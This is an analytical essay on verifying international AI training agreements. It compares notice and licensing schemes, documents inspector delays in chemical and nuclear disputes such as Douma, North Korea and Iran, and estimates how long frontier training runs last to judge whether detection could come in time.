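A small change to the EU's rule would remove most of the delay by requiring a developer to send its notice before starting the run, not just to make its estimate by then. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, lists what such a notice could contain. The developer would give the cluster's location, owner, main energy source, total computing power and security measures. It would also say who will test the model and how many weeks they will have. An inspectorate could compare the location and computing power with chip sales and satellite images, and plan a visit for the first day of the run.

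Developers would object that if they give notice of a training run, rivals will learn when the next model is coming and how much compute it will use. Notifying a confidential office is less risky than publishing the notice, but the office becomes a target for spies.

Under a licensing system, a developer must wait for permission before starting, so if officials take three weeks to decide, the run starts three weeks later, rather than getting three weeks further along while they read a notice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that its proposed notices could lead to a system requiring developers to register before using computing power on a large scale. Developers would then have a commercial reason to comply, because cloud companies would turn away anyone without a registration. This would do less to restrain a company that owns its chips. The board also warns that developers could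 evade some hardware-based checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions, which would also let them avoid licences that only some countries require.

Officials don't need to know much about AI to receive a notice, but they need expertise to judge a licence application, and neither the United States nor China has an agency equipped for that. A government that issued its own licences could also approve a run that the treaty forbids, so the inspectorate would need a copy of every licence, with enough detail to check it against the treaty's limits.

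With simultaneous notice, a developer sends the same notice to its government and the inspectorate at the same time, so the inspectorate doesn't have to wait for the government to pass it on. In the American chemical example, this would save up to 10 days. The inspectorate could also compare the firm's notice with the government's own declaration and ask about any difference. The chemical treaty already handles requests for challenge inspections this way. Under the UN board's proposal, developers would notify either their government or an international body, so the inspectorate might still have to wait for governments to pass the notices on.

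Governments may refuse to let a firm's notice leave the country before officials have checked it for secrets. As a compromise, the firm could immediately send the inspectorate only the start date, location and planned compute, and the government could forward the rest after its check.

All of these measures rely on developers to file the required paperwork, or on cloud companies to refuse customers who have not filed it. When a government trains a model on its own chips, it decides whether to send the notice, issue the licence or tell the inspectorate. Inspectors would then have to learn of the run from another source, such as intelligence, a whistleblower or monitoring equipment already installed at the site.

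## How long inspectors waited in disputed cases

Inspectors have often had to ask a suspected government to open its own sites, and the dates are public for some of the best-known disputes. If inspectors give the shortest notice allowed, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires that they get into an undeclared site within five days. In the disputes below, inspectors waited at least 11 days, and in some they never got in.

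### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The five-day limit has never been tested in a real case, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for inspectors, according to Tucker (2002), *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries discussed a hypothetical challenge inspection.

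An accuser has to come forward and show the Executive Council its evidence, some of which may come from spies. In the workshop's story, an American doctor working abroad had met a worker from the suspected factory, someone had intercepted a phone call between two of its managers, and infrared images showed unusual activity at night. Sharing this evidence with the Council's 41 member governments could help the suspect find the sources. The suspect might also retaliate by requesting an inspection in the accuser's country.

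The accuser may then gain little from requesting an inspection. The workshop's participants thought that a state with filled chemical munitions in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out, because refusing would harm it less than being caught. If inspectors did get in, they would more likely find unexplained anomalies than proof, and after years without an inspection the public would expect proof. The participants still called the first request long overdue, because the right to request an inspection doesn't deter states if it is never used.

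Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 33 arms-control treaties and conclude that challenge inspections go unused when a great power backs the violator. The great power can't easily get enough votes to stop an inspection, but it can protect the violator from the consequences, as Russia did for Syria by repeatedly vetoing Security Council resolutions about chemical weapons. The three researchers therefore want unusual computing activity to trigger AI inspections automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be the most important states to inspect, and both hold Security Council vetoes.

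In *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, Naidu Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, more charitably attributed the absence of any challenge inspection request in 16 years to trust between member states. That explanation became harder to believe after Syria joined the convention in late 2013. OPCW investigators have since blamed Syrian government forces for several chemical attacks, but no state has requested a challenge inspection. States have been more willing to use the treaty's milder option of asking formal questions. In October 2021, 45 of them questioned Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied within the 10-day limit, largely with questions of its own.

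Even so, review conferences in 2003 and 2008 told the inspectorate to stay prepared for a challenge inspection and report any problems (OPCW, 2022). The Arms Control Association (2021), an American research and advocacy group, urged member states to set a precedent by using the procedure.

### Douma, 2018

Syria gave states an obvious occasion to request a challenge inspection. On the evening of 7 April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town about ten kilometres from central Damascus. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) puts the death toll at about 43, and its subtitle calls such a request "uncharted territory".

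No state requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW instead sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which had worked in Syria since 2014 under an arrangement with the government. The mission can deploy without a formal accusation from any state, which is another reason the challenge procedure went unused.

On 10 April, the OPCW asked Syria to arrange a visit, and Syria and Russia asked the OPCW to investigate. Nine inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April, just after American, British and French missiles hit Syrian targets. Syrian and Russian officials told them that security problems in Douma still had to be solved, and offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus for interviews. On 17 April, United Nations security officers scouted two places in the town. A crowd gathered at one, and the officers came under fire at the other. The inspectors entered Douma on 21 April.

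The inspectors had waited 11 days, four to reach Damascus and seven to cover the last ten kilometres. Western governments accused Syria and Russia of stalling so that someone could tamper with the evidence, and both denied it. The gunfire shows there was some danger. But Syrian and Russian forces controlled the town by then, so the inspectors depended on one side of the dispute to tell them when it was safe.

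Evidence survived the delay because chlorine reacts with wood and other materials and leaves compounds behind, even though the gas itself disperses quickly. In March 2019, almost 11 months after the attack, the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

### North Korea, 1993

The IAEA's closest equivalent to a challenge inspection is the special inspection, which it can request when a country's declarations and the agency's routine inspections leave too many questions unanswered. Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA can start the process itself, but it has rarely done so, and the best-known attempt failed.

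North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, once, in 1990. The IAEA's samples pointed to several rounds of separation. Inspectors wanted to check two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from the separation, because the waste would show how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea said the places were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme.

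On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused. Later that month the agency's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, looked at American satellite photographs of the sites in a closed session. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in within a month. On 12 March, 31 days after Blix's request, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April.

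The Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider, and in June North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. The inspectors still didn't see the waste sites. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the Yongbyon reactor and put off the full accounting until foreign companies had built much of a replacement power plant. The companies never finished the plant. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and left the treaty the following month.

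The IAEA had detected the discrepancy within months of its first inspections and had American intelligence to support its request, but neither helped once the government refused. The request also nearly ended routine inspections in the country.

### The 24-day procedure

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers put a time limit on arguments about access. It applied to places that Iran had not declared, and it worked like this:

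1. The IAEA told Iran why a place worried it and asked for an explanation. This stage had no deadline.
2. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it requested access in writing and gave its reasons. This was day 0. Iran could propose another way to settle the matter.
3. If the two sides had not settled it by day 14, the dispute went to a Joint Commission with eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union.
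4. By day 21, the commission had to advise what Iran should do, either by consensus or with at least five votes.
5. By day 24, Iran had to do it.

The Western members could supply the five votes needed without Russia, China or Iran. If Iran still refused, the deal's members could discuss a complaint for up to 35 more days before it went to the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The wait from the first request for access to renewed sanctions could therefore be 89 days.

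Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared this to giving a drug dealer 24 days' notice of a search. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary and a nuclear physicist, replied that uranium is much harder to get rid of than drugs. A good precedent supported him. In 2003 Iran kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric for several months and renovated the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. Defenders of the limit also pointed out that the 24 days applied only to disputes. The agency could normally visit on a day's notice, and satellites could watch a site while the two sides argued.

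Critics, including former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, worried more about small-scale work and activities that involve no nuclear material. Iran could model a warhead on a computer, test conventional explosives or make centrifuge parts, then clear the room within 24 days. Nobody had an equally good answer to this concern, because swabs can't detect that someone ran a calculation.

Training an AI model is a calculation too, and an operator can delete the logs in much less than 24 days. Electricity bills and chip sales records might survive, but they would show little more than that a cluster had been busy. The nuclear debate was mostly about whether inspectors could prove a violation afterwards, but a developer that used the 24 days to finish its training run would have its model even if the evidence survived.

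### Two Iranian sites in 2020

Iran soon showed how long a dispute over access could last without the 24-day limit. In the summer of 2019, the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material at several places, and in late January 2020 it requested access to two of them. It made the request under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, normally at 24 hours' notice. Iran was applying the protocol voluntarily.

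Iran refused, saying that the questions came from fabricated intelligence, by which it meant documents Israel had taken from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and that the agency had no right to reopen old matters. In June the Board of Governors called on Iran to give access, with Russia and China voting against. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement in Tehran on 26 August. Inspectors had visited one of the places by 4 September, after waiting about seven months, and went to the other at the end of the month, after about eight.

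The IAEA is not publicly known to have invoked the 24-day procedure in this case or any other. The United States had left the deal in 2018, which weakened the threat behind the procedure.

Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at both places, even though satellite images had shown what looked like a clean-up at one and Iran had demolished most of the buildings at the other many years before. Moniz was right that uranium lasts. The inspectors could still learn something after waiting eight months because they were investigating work from nearly two decades earlier.

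### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency asked to see it immediately, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country for their safety.

On 2 July, Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions had been met. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a report from early September, lists the summer's exchanges by date. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so a check of Iran's stock was already overdue.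 In August Iran proposed that inspectors request visits to undamaged sites case by case. For the bombed sites, Iran would send a report up to a month after any agreement, and only then negotiate access.

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant on 27 August, and on 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Over the next two days, the agency gave 14 days' notice of 11 visits to undamaged sites, but Iran at first allowed only the one at the Tehran Research Reactor, according to the IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran let inspectors into more of the undamaged sites over the following weeks.

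Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Security Council, said on 20 October that the IAEA should send requests to his secretariat for review, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. On 11 November, Iran told the IAEA in writing that any cooperation depended on the Council's decision. Nine days later, after the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a critical resolution, Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

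The IAEA tried again on 6 February 2026, asking to see the Isfahan plant and a nearby tunnel complex that had held highly enriched uranium before the war. Satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance. Iran repeated its earlier position the same day and added that both places had been attacked. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency even offered to begin by examining the plant's design in an office in Tehran. Ten days after that offer, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its work in Iran until an inspection at Bushehr in early June.

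A preliminary deal between the United States and Iran that summer didn't open the bombed sites to inspectors. Grossi said the deal required access, but Iran kept the key sites closed pending a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. On 22 June, an Iranian spokesman said cooperation would continue under the existing framework and the Security Council's decision, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, gave a different reason in August, saying inspectors could not enter damaged sites until a protocol for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

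The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3. Russia and China voted against, and since both have vetoes on the Council, action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, defends the 15-month gap as patience meant to give Iran more chances to comply.

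By late November, inspectors had still not entered any of the bombed sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The four Western governments maintained that no technical obstacle remained. The agency didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 29 November Eslami gave another reason for refusing, saying the agency could not demand inspections of sites under threat while it declined to condemn the attacks on them (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran's supreme leader Khamenei orders intelligence overhaul*).

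Some of Iran's objections are reasonable, because inspectors can't work safely in a country under bombardment. They are less convincing for the months between the wars, when Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites but kept them out of the places where the uranium was.

### Where the time went

| Dispute | Access sought | Access granted | Wait | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, two suspected waste sites | 9 February 1993 | Never | No end | Refusal |
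| Syria, Douma | 10 April 2018 | 21 April 2018 | 11 days | Travel for 4 days, then security clearance for 7 |
| Iran, two undeclared places | Late January 2020 | By 4 September and in late September 2020 | About 7 and 8 months | Refusal |
| Iran, new Isfahan enrichment plant | 12 June 2025 | Not by end of November 2026 | More than 17 months | War, then refusal |
| Iran, Isfahan tunnel complex | 6 February 2026 | Not by end of November 2026 | More than 9 months | Refusal, then a second war |

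The table counts from when inspectors formally asked for access, so it leaves out the time they spent deciding to ask. For the two Iranian sites, about half a year passed between the IAEA's first questions and its request. In North Korea, months passed between the first suspicious samples and Blix's letter. The OPCW needed only three days after the Douma attack, because people around the world had seen pictures of the victims. A secret training run would produce no such pictures, so inspectors would probably have to piece together a case from power use, chip sales and informants, much as the IAEA did with Iran.

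After inspectors asked for access, most of the delay came from governments refusing it. In both countries, the agency could only report to its Board, and the Board could only call for cooperation or refer the matter to the Security Council, none of which gets inspectors into a site. An AI treaty could set shorter deadlines for these steps, but that would shorten a refusal only if the government feared the consequences of letting a deadline pass.

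In the challenge inspection imagined at Tucker's workshop, logistics took days even though the host was willing. The inspection needed 30 people, but the two airlines flying to the country had only ten free seats each per flight and no charter plane was available, so the team could not all travel on the same day. After arrival, the chemists would need four to six hours to unpack and test their laboratory. During a real practice inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. The OPCW also didn't recruit experts in forensic computing, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. An AI inspectorate would need such experts on call, but money can solve the problems of hiring people and chartering planes.

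Practice inspections in Britain, where officials were cooperating, suggest that secrecy need not cause long waits. The officials concluded that they could give inspectors some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the staff prepared carefully.

### The cases that leave no record

The five waits come from well-known disputes, so they can't be used to estimate how long inspectors typically wait. Ordinary visits rarely make the news. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, and most of them pass without a public dispute. Inspectors were inside Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, a month before the bombing. Even in the tense autumn that followed, by Iran's count, there had been 11 inspections since the end of August. The table also can't be used to estimate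 how often a government would refuse to open a data centre.

The cases in the table are also unusual. Each government already had a hostile relationship with the states that suspected it, and war interfered with three of the five requests. A government that had recently signed an AI treaty because it wanted the other side to comply would have more reason to cooperate, at least at first.

The record may also make the system look faster than it is. The table includes only disputes in which somebody asked for access, so it leaves out every suspicion that a government kept to itself. The United States accused Iran over chemical weapons but never requested an inspection, so there was no date from which to measure a wait.

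## How long frontier training runs last

Among the largest models with public figures, training usually lasts about three months, but a developer with enough chips could pass a legal threshold within days. Critics of state-routed inspections usually assume a run of a few weeks. An 11-day wait, like the one at Douma, would leave inspectors plenty of time to catch a three-month run but no time to catch a three-day one.

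### About three months in the known cases

Most of what outsiders know about training times comes from a database that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from developers' papers, announcements and news articles. Epoch records the time that passes during training, so ten chips working for an hour count as one hour. It counts every phase of training, but if a developer builds on an older published model, it leaves out the time spent training that older model. The database gives a training time for only 558 of its 3,731 models.

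Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 onwards, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Across notable models of every kind since 2010, including image and game-playing systems, training time grew more slowly, at 1.2-fold a year.

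According to Epoch's list of individual models, training took 15 days for GPT-3 (2020), 64 days for Google's PaLM (2022) and 95 days for GPT-4 (2023). After that, the biggest runs stopped getting longer. The six models on the list that used more than 10^25 operations (GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3) all took between 89 and 104 days. Grok 3, from February 2025, used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but took five fewer days, so the extra compute must have come from more or faster chips.

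Some of these lengths are rough. Epoch AI used secondhand reports to estimate GPT-4's hardware and training duration for its compute figure, according to *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods.

Epoch also expects an economic limit on the useful length of a training run. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that needs a model by a certain date can start now with today's technology, or start later with better technology and less time. If each year of waiting makes a day of computing g times as valuable, a run of T years is worth T × g^(−T), which is highest when T = 1/ln g. Epoch estimates that better methods multiply the value of compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.35, so g is about 4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in those inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the length of frontier runs kept growing 1.4-fold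 a year, it would reach the limit around May 2027.

*Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this model with past runs. The lengths of those runs are consistent with all but the shortest limits the model can produce, but two of its assumptions were false and the data did not support its reasoning. The post still predicts that a limit of about a year will hold while hardware and methods improve at their recent pace. Faster progress would lower the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, the formula would give 4.6 months.

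### Fewer figures since 2025

Epoch's list has only three entries from 2025, the latest from July, and none from 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training duration for several of the models that used the most resources. Even developers that let anyone download their models rarely publish it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 such releases and found that only two met their standard for disclosing how long development took. Some others gave chip-hours but too little detail about the stage of training.

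The best recent records come from smaller projects. The fullest is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, trained an open model. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days from the start of training to final evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. The main pretraining run took 9.5 days on half the cluster and 35 more on all of it. Two shorter stages, on selected data and on longer documents, brought pretraining to about 47 days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took the other nine.

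*EngGPT2* (2026) describes an even smaller run, with 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 older A100 chips, another week of training on a reduced cluster and about 10 days of fine-tuning. Epoch lists LG's EXAONE 4.0 at 133 days, 44 more than Llama 3.1 405B, though it used about 7% as much compute. A run can be long simply because the developer had few chips.

More is known about two older models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations over 89 days. For DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, the duration has to be calculated from the training cost and the number of chips. Ettinger and colleagues quote a cost of $5.576 million for time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At $2 an hour, the price they use for their own chips, that buys about 2.8 million chip-hours. *Dion3* (2026) puts DeepSeek's cluster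 at 2,048 chips, so the training would have taken about 57 days.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the months before

All these figures depend on where a training run begins and ends. Pretraining usually takes most of the compute. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts problems, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Laboratories can repeat or extend this stage long after pretraining ends. The Olmo team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days after its first release and published the result as a new model, Olmo 3.1.

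That extension used only 224 chips, less than a quarter of the cluster. The end of pretraining may therefore matter more to an inspector than the end of training. By then the part that needs the large cluster is done, and the developer can finish on a smaller cluster elsewhere. Reinforcement learning is also harder to recognise than pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the energy used to build Olmo 3 and found that most of the energy for its reasoning model's reinforcement learning went on generating the model's attempts at problems, which is the same work chips do when answering customers' questions. The chips that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for those attempts.

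Months of experiments come before the final run. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million chip-hours for Olmo 3, of which 82% went to tests, failed runs and comparisons of methods. That development work would have kept a 1,024-chip cluster busy for about nine months. It took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pretraining and more than 91% for every later stage. Morrison and colleagues also report an estimate by Denain and Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final runs took only 10% to 23% of spending on research computing at three major AI companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list other uses of that money, including synthetic data and models that the company never releases.

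Little of this earlier work would count under a rule about training runs. The EU's total, for example, leaves out failed experiments. Most experiments are also far smaller than the final run. The Olmo team developed its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying them to the larger one. An inspectorate that learned of the experiments would have months of warning, but the experiments would break no rule, and a developer preparing a forbidden run would look much like one preparing a permitted run.

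The pace of releases doesn't show how long a run takes either. Leading laboratories now release new models every few months or faster. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that xAI had finished the base training of a model with 1.5 trillion parameters and was moving on to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By mid-July, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, xAI was using that model as Grok 4.5 and was a week from finishing the initial training of a larger successor. If the second run started only after the first ended, it lasted 12 weeks at most. But a company with a large enough cluster can run both at once, and then the gap between releases is much shorter than either run.

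### Working out the length of a run

Rearranging the earlier calculation, and allowing for the time that chips spend idle or waiting for each other, gives

T = C / (N × p × u)

Here T is the length of the run in seconds, C the number of operations, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, and u the share of that peak that the run achieves. Epoch rearranges the same relation to estimate the training compute of models whose developers give only the hardware and the duration.

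A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that peak, does 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives times for other run and cluster sizes, all at 40% of peak.

| Operations | 10,000 chips at 10^15 | 100,000 chips at 10^15 | 500,000 chips at 2.5 × 10^15 |
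|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 29 days | 3 days | 6 hours |
| 10^26 (American state thresholds) | 289 days | 29 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^27 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 23 days |

Passing the American thresholds can take from a few days to most of a year, depending on the cluster, so a run of a few weeks is only one of the cases in this table. On 100,000 chips, Meta's 89-day run for Llama 3.1 405B would take 11 days, and GPT-4's 95-day run would take six.

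The speed of 10^15 operations per second is close to the H100's peak. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on a set of Turkish legal models, uses the same figure for that peak as the European Commission. The assumed 40% utilization is also realistic. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%, and Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% on Olmo 3. The smaller EngGPT2 run averaged 21%. At that rate, the 29-day run would take 55 days, and at 50% it would take 23.

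Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, and the H100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a large Nvidia model, describes pretraining with most of the arithmetic in a 4-bit format, which chips process faster. Epoch counts operations the same way in every format, so a run with the same count can take much less time at lower precision.

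Real runs also take longer than the formula predicts, because machines fail. The Olmo team's software processed 1,960 tokens (pieces of words) a second on each chip. At that speed, 1,024 chips would finish the main pretraining run of 5.5 trillion tokens in about 32 days. The run actually took the equivalent of about 40 days on the full cluster, a quarter more, counting each day on half the cluster as half a day. The shortest times in the table are the least realistic, because if a small model were split across hundreds of thousands of chips, most of them would be waiting for data from the others.

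A developer can also change the number of chips, N, during the run. The Olmo team's main pretraining run lasted 44.5 days, but it would have lasted about 80 if the team had stayed on 512 chips. An inspectorate that estimated the finishing date from the cluster it saw in the first week would have expected the run to end five weeks later than it did. Epoch considers it feasible, with some engineering effort, to add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

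### The clusters of late 2026

Clusters of 100,000 chips are no longer exceptional. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, as ずんこ。 reported in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* (2026), an article on a Japanese gaming site. The Colossus cluster had about 200,000 chips when xAI trained Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s in mid-2026 and drew 1.1 gigawatts. At 40% of peak performance, the whole data centre could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days.

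The 2.3-day run assumes the table's largest cluster, which has 500,000 chips, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second. Its peak speed equals that of 1.25 million H100s, nearly twice New Carlisle's, though Epoch's figure for New Carlisle dates from the middle of the year. Owners also seldom give a whole site to one job, because they need chips for customers and for experiments, which take most of a laboratory's research computing.

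So far, developers have trained bigger models on bigger clusters, and most large runs since 2022 have lasted two to four months. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, was the largest run Epoch knew of in mid-2026. It would take about 72 days on 200,000 chips running at 40% of the peak speed in the table. The run would pass 10^25 operations on the second day and 10^26 after about two weeks. Under a cap of 10^26, inspectors would have had about 58 days to catch the violation before the run ended.

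A developer that wants the strongest possible model has reason to train for months, whatever the threshold is. A developer that only wants a model somewhat beyond the threshold can finish as fast as its chips allow, and each new generation of clusters shortens that time if the threshold stays the same.

Better methods also shorten training runs. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the American start-up Magic reports that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the operations. Magic used roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations, about half of GPT-3's pretraining compute. On paper, 100,000 chips could do that in a little over an hour. Predicting text well is only part of what makes a finished model useful, and the model would still need reinforcement learning. But the pretraining would fall far below any threshold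 now in law, so nobody would have to report it.

A secret cluster would probably be smaller, and therefore slower, because 10,000 chips are easier to hide than 500,000. With 10,000 H100s, 10^26 operations would take 289 days, slightly past the point at which Epoch thinks developers would do better to wait for new technology. Inspectors would have most of a year to find the run, if they had a reason to look. They would already know where to find a data centre with declared customers, but its owner could switch enough chips to a forbidden run to finish it within days.

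### "Multiple months" as a definition

Large training runs on record have lasted longer than the weeks that critics assume, and other researchers have assumed longer runs too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as the use of "thousands of AI chips for multiple months", so that verification does not intrude on smaller projects. That definition fairly described known frontier runs when the review came out in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about two months to train on some 2,000 chips, and the six biggest models on Epoch's list took about three.

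By late 2026 the definition no longer fits every run of that size. Five thousand chips working for 90 days provide 450,000 chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips can do the same amount of computing in four and a half days, and 500,000 of the faster chips can do it in about nine hours. A treaty could cover these shorter runs by defining its scope in operations, or in chip-days adjusted for chip speed. Changing the inspectors' routines would be harder, because checks designed for months of activity, such as quarterly reports or monthly reviews of electricity use, could all come after a run of four and a half days had ended.

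## Calculating whether detection would come in time

A training run of 10^26 operations lasts about 29 days on 100,000 chips and 2.3 days on 500,000 faster ones. Whether inspectors can catch either run in time depends on which deadline they must meet. They may need to arrive before training ends, before anyone copies the weights, or before anyone uses the finished model.

### What inspectors have to be in time for

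The simplest deadline is the end of the run, because until then a government can stop the violation by switching off the chips. But an operator can copy the weights before then. Developers save them regularly during training so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out the whole run, and an operator who expects inspectors could send each saved copy to another site. Anyone with a second cluster could resume training from the unfinished copy. The owner may not use the model until weeks or months after the run. If inspectors arrive in between, a government can still order the owner to delete the weights, though it can't check that no copies remain.

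*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for warnings that are "early", meaning they come before the violating country has gained a meaningful advantage in AI development, and "reliable", meaning a violation would very probably come to light. This definition of "early" could fit any of the three deadlines, depending on when a secret model begins to help its owner.

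Daley argues that detection must come before a model is copied, after which it provides "information, not a warning". His example agreement does not cap the models, so warning is the main thing each country gets from the other. He therefore wants chips to send reports on their work during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and consequences such as stricter inspections or suspended market access.

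Late information is still useful to a country that can respond by resuming its own work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader can end its own pause, provided it has not yet been overtaken. The time to detect the cheating plus the time to restart must therefore be less than the time the follower needs to catch up, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Inspectors who missed a 29-day run but found evidence of it six months later would still be in time.

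This margin shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which cuts the follower's catch-up time to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. If the follower started cheating after a year and inspectors took ten months to notice, the follower would already be ahead. Two countries that start even have no margin, since any secret progress puts one of them ahead. The time inspectors have to detect cheating then depends on how large a lead would be decisive.

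Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do, but they help explain the disagreement over deadlines. Detecting a run after it ends is soon enough if other countries can make up a lead of a few months, but not if a single new model could give its owner a permanent advantage. Daley doubts that the leading country would accept monitoring at all if such an advantage were possible.

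### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA bases its deadlines on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) says that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency assumes that the state already has all the necessary plants, has tested the process, and has the non-nuclear parts of the bomb ready. Its goals for detecting a sudden diversion were as follows:

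| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

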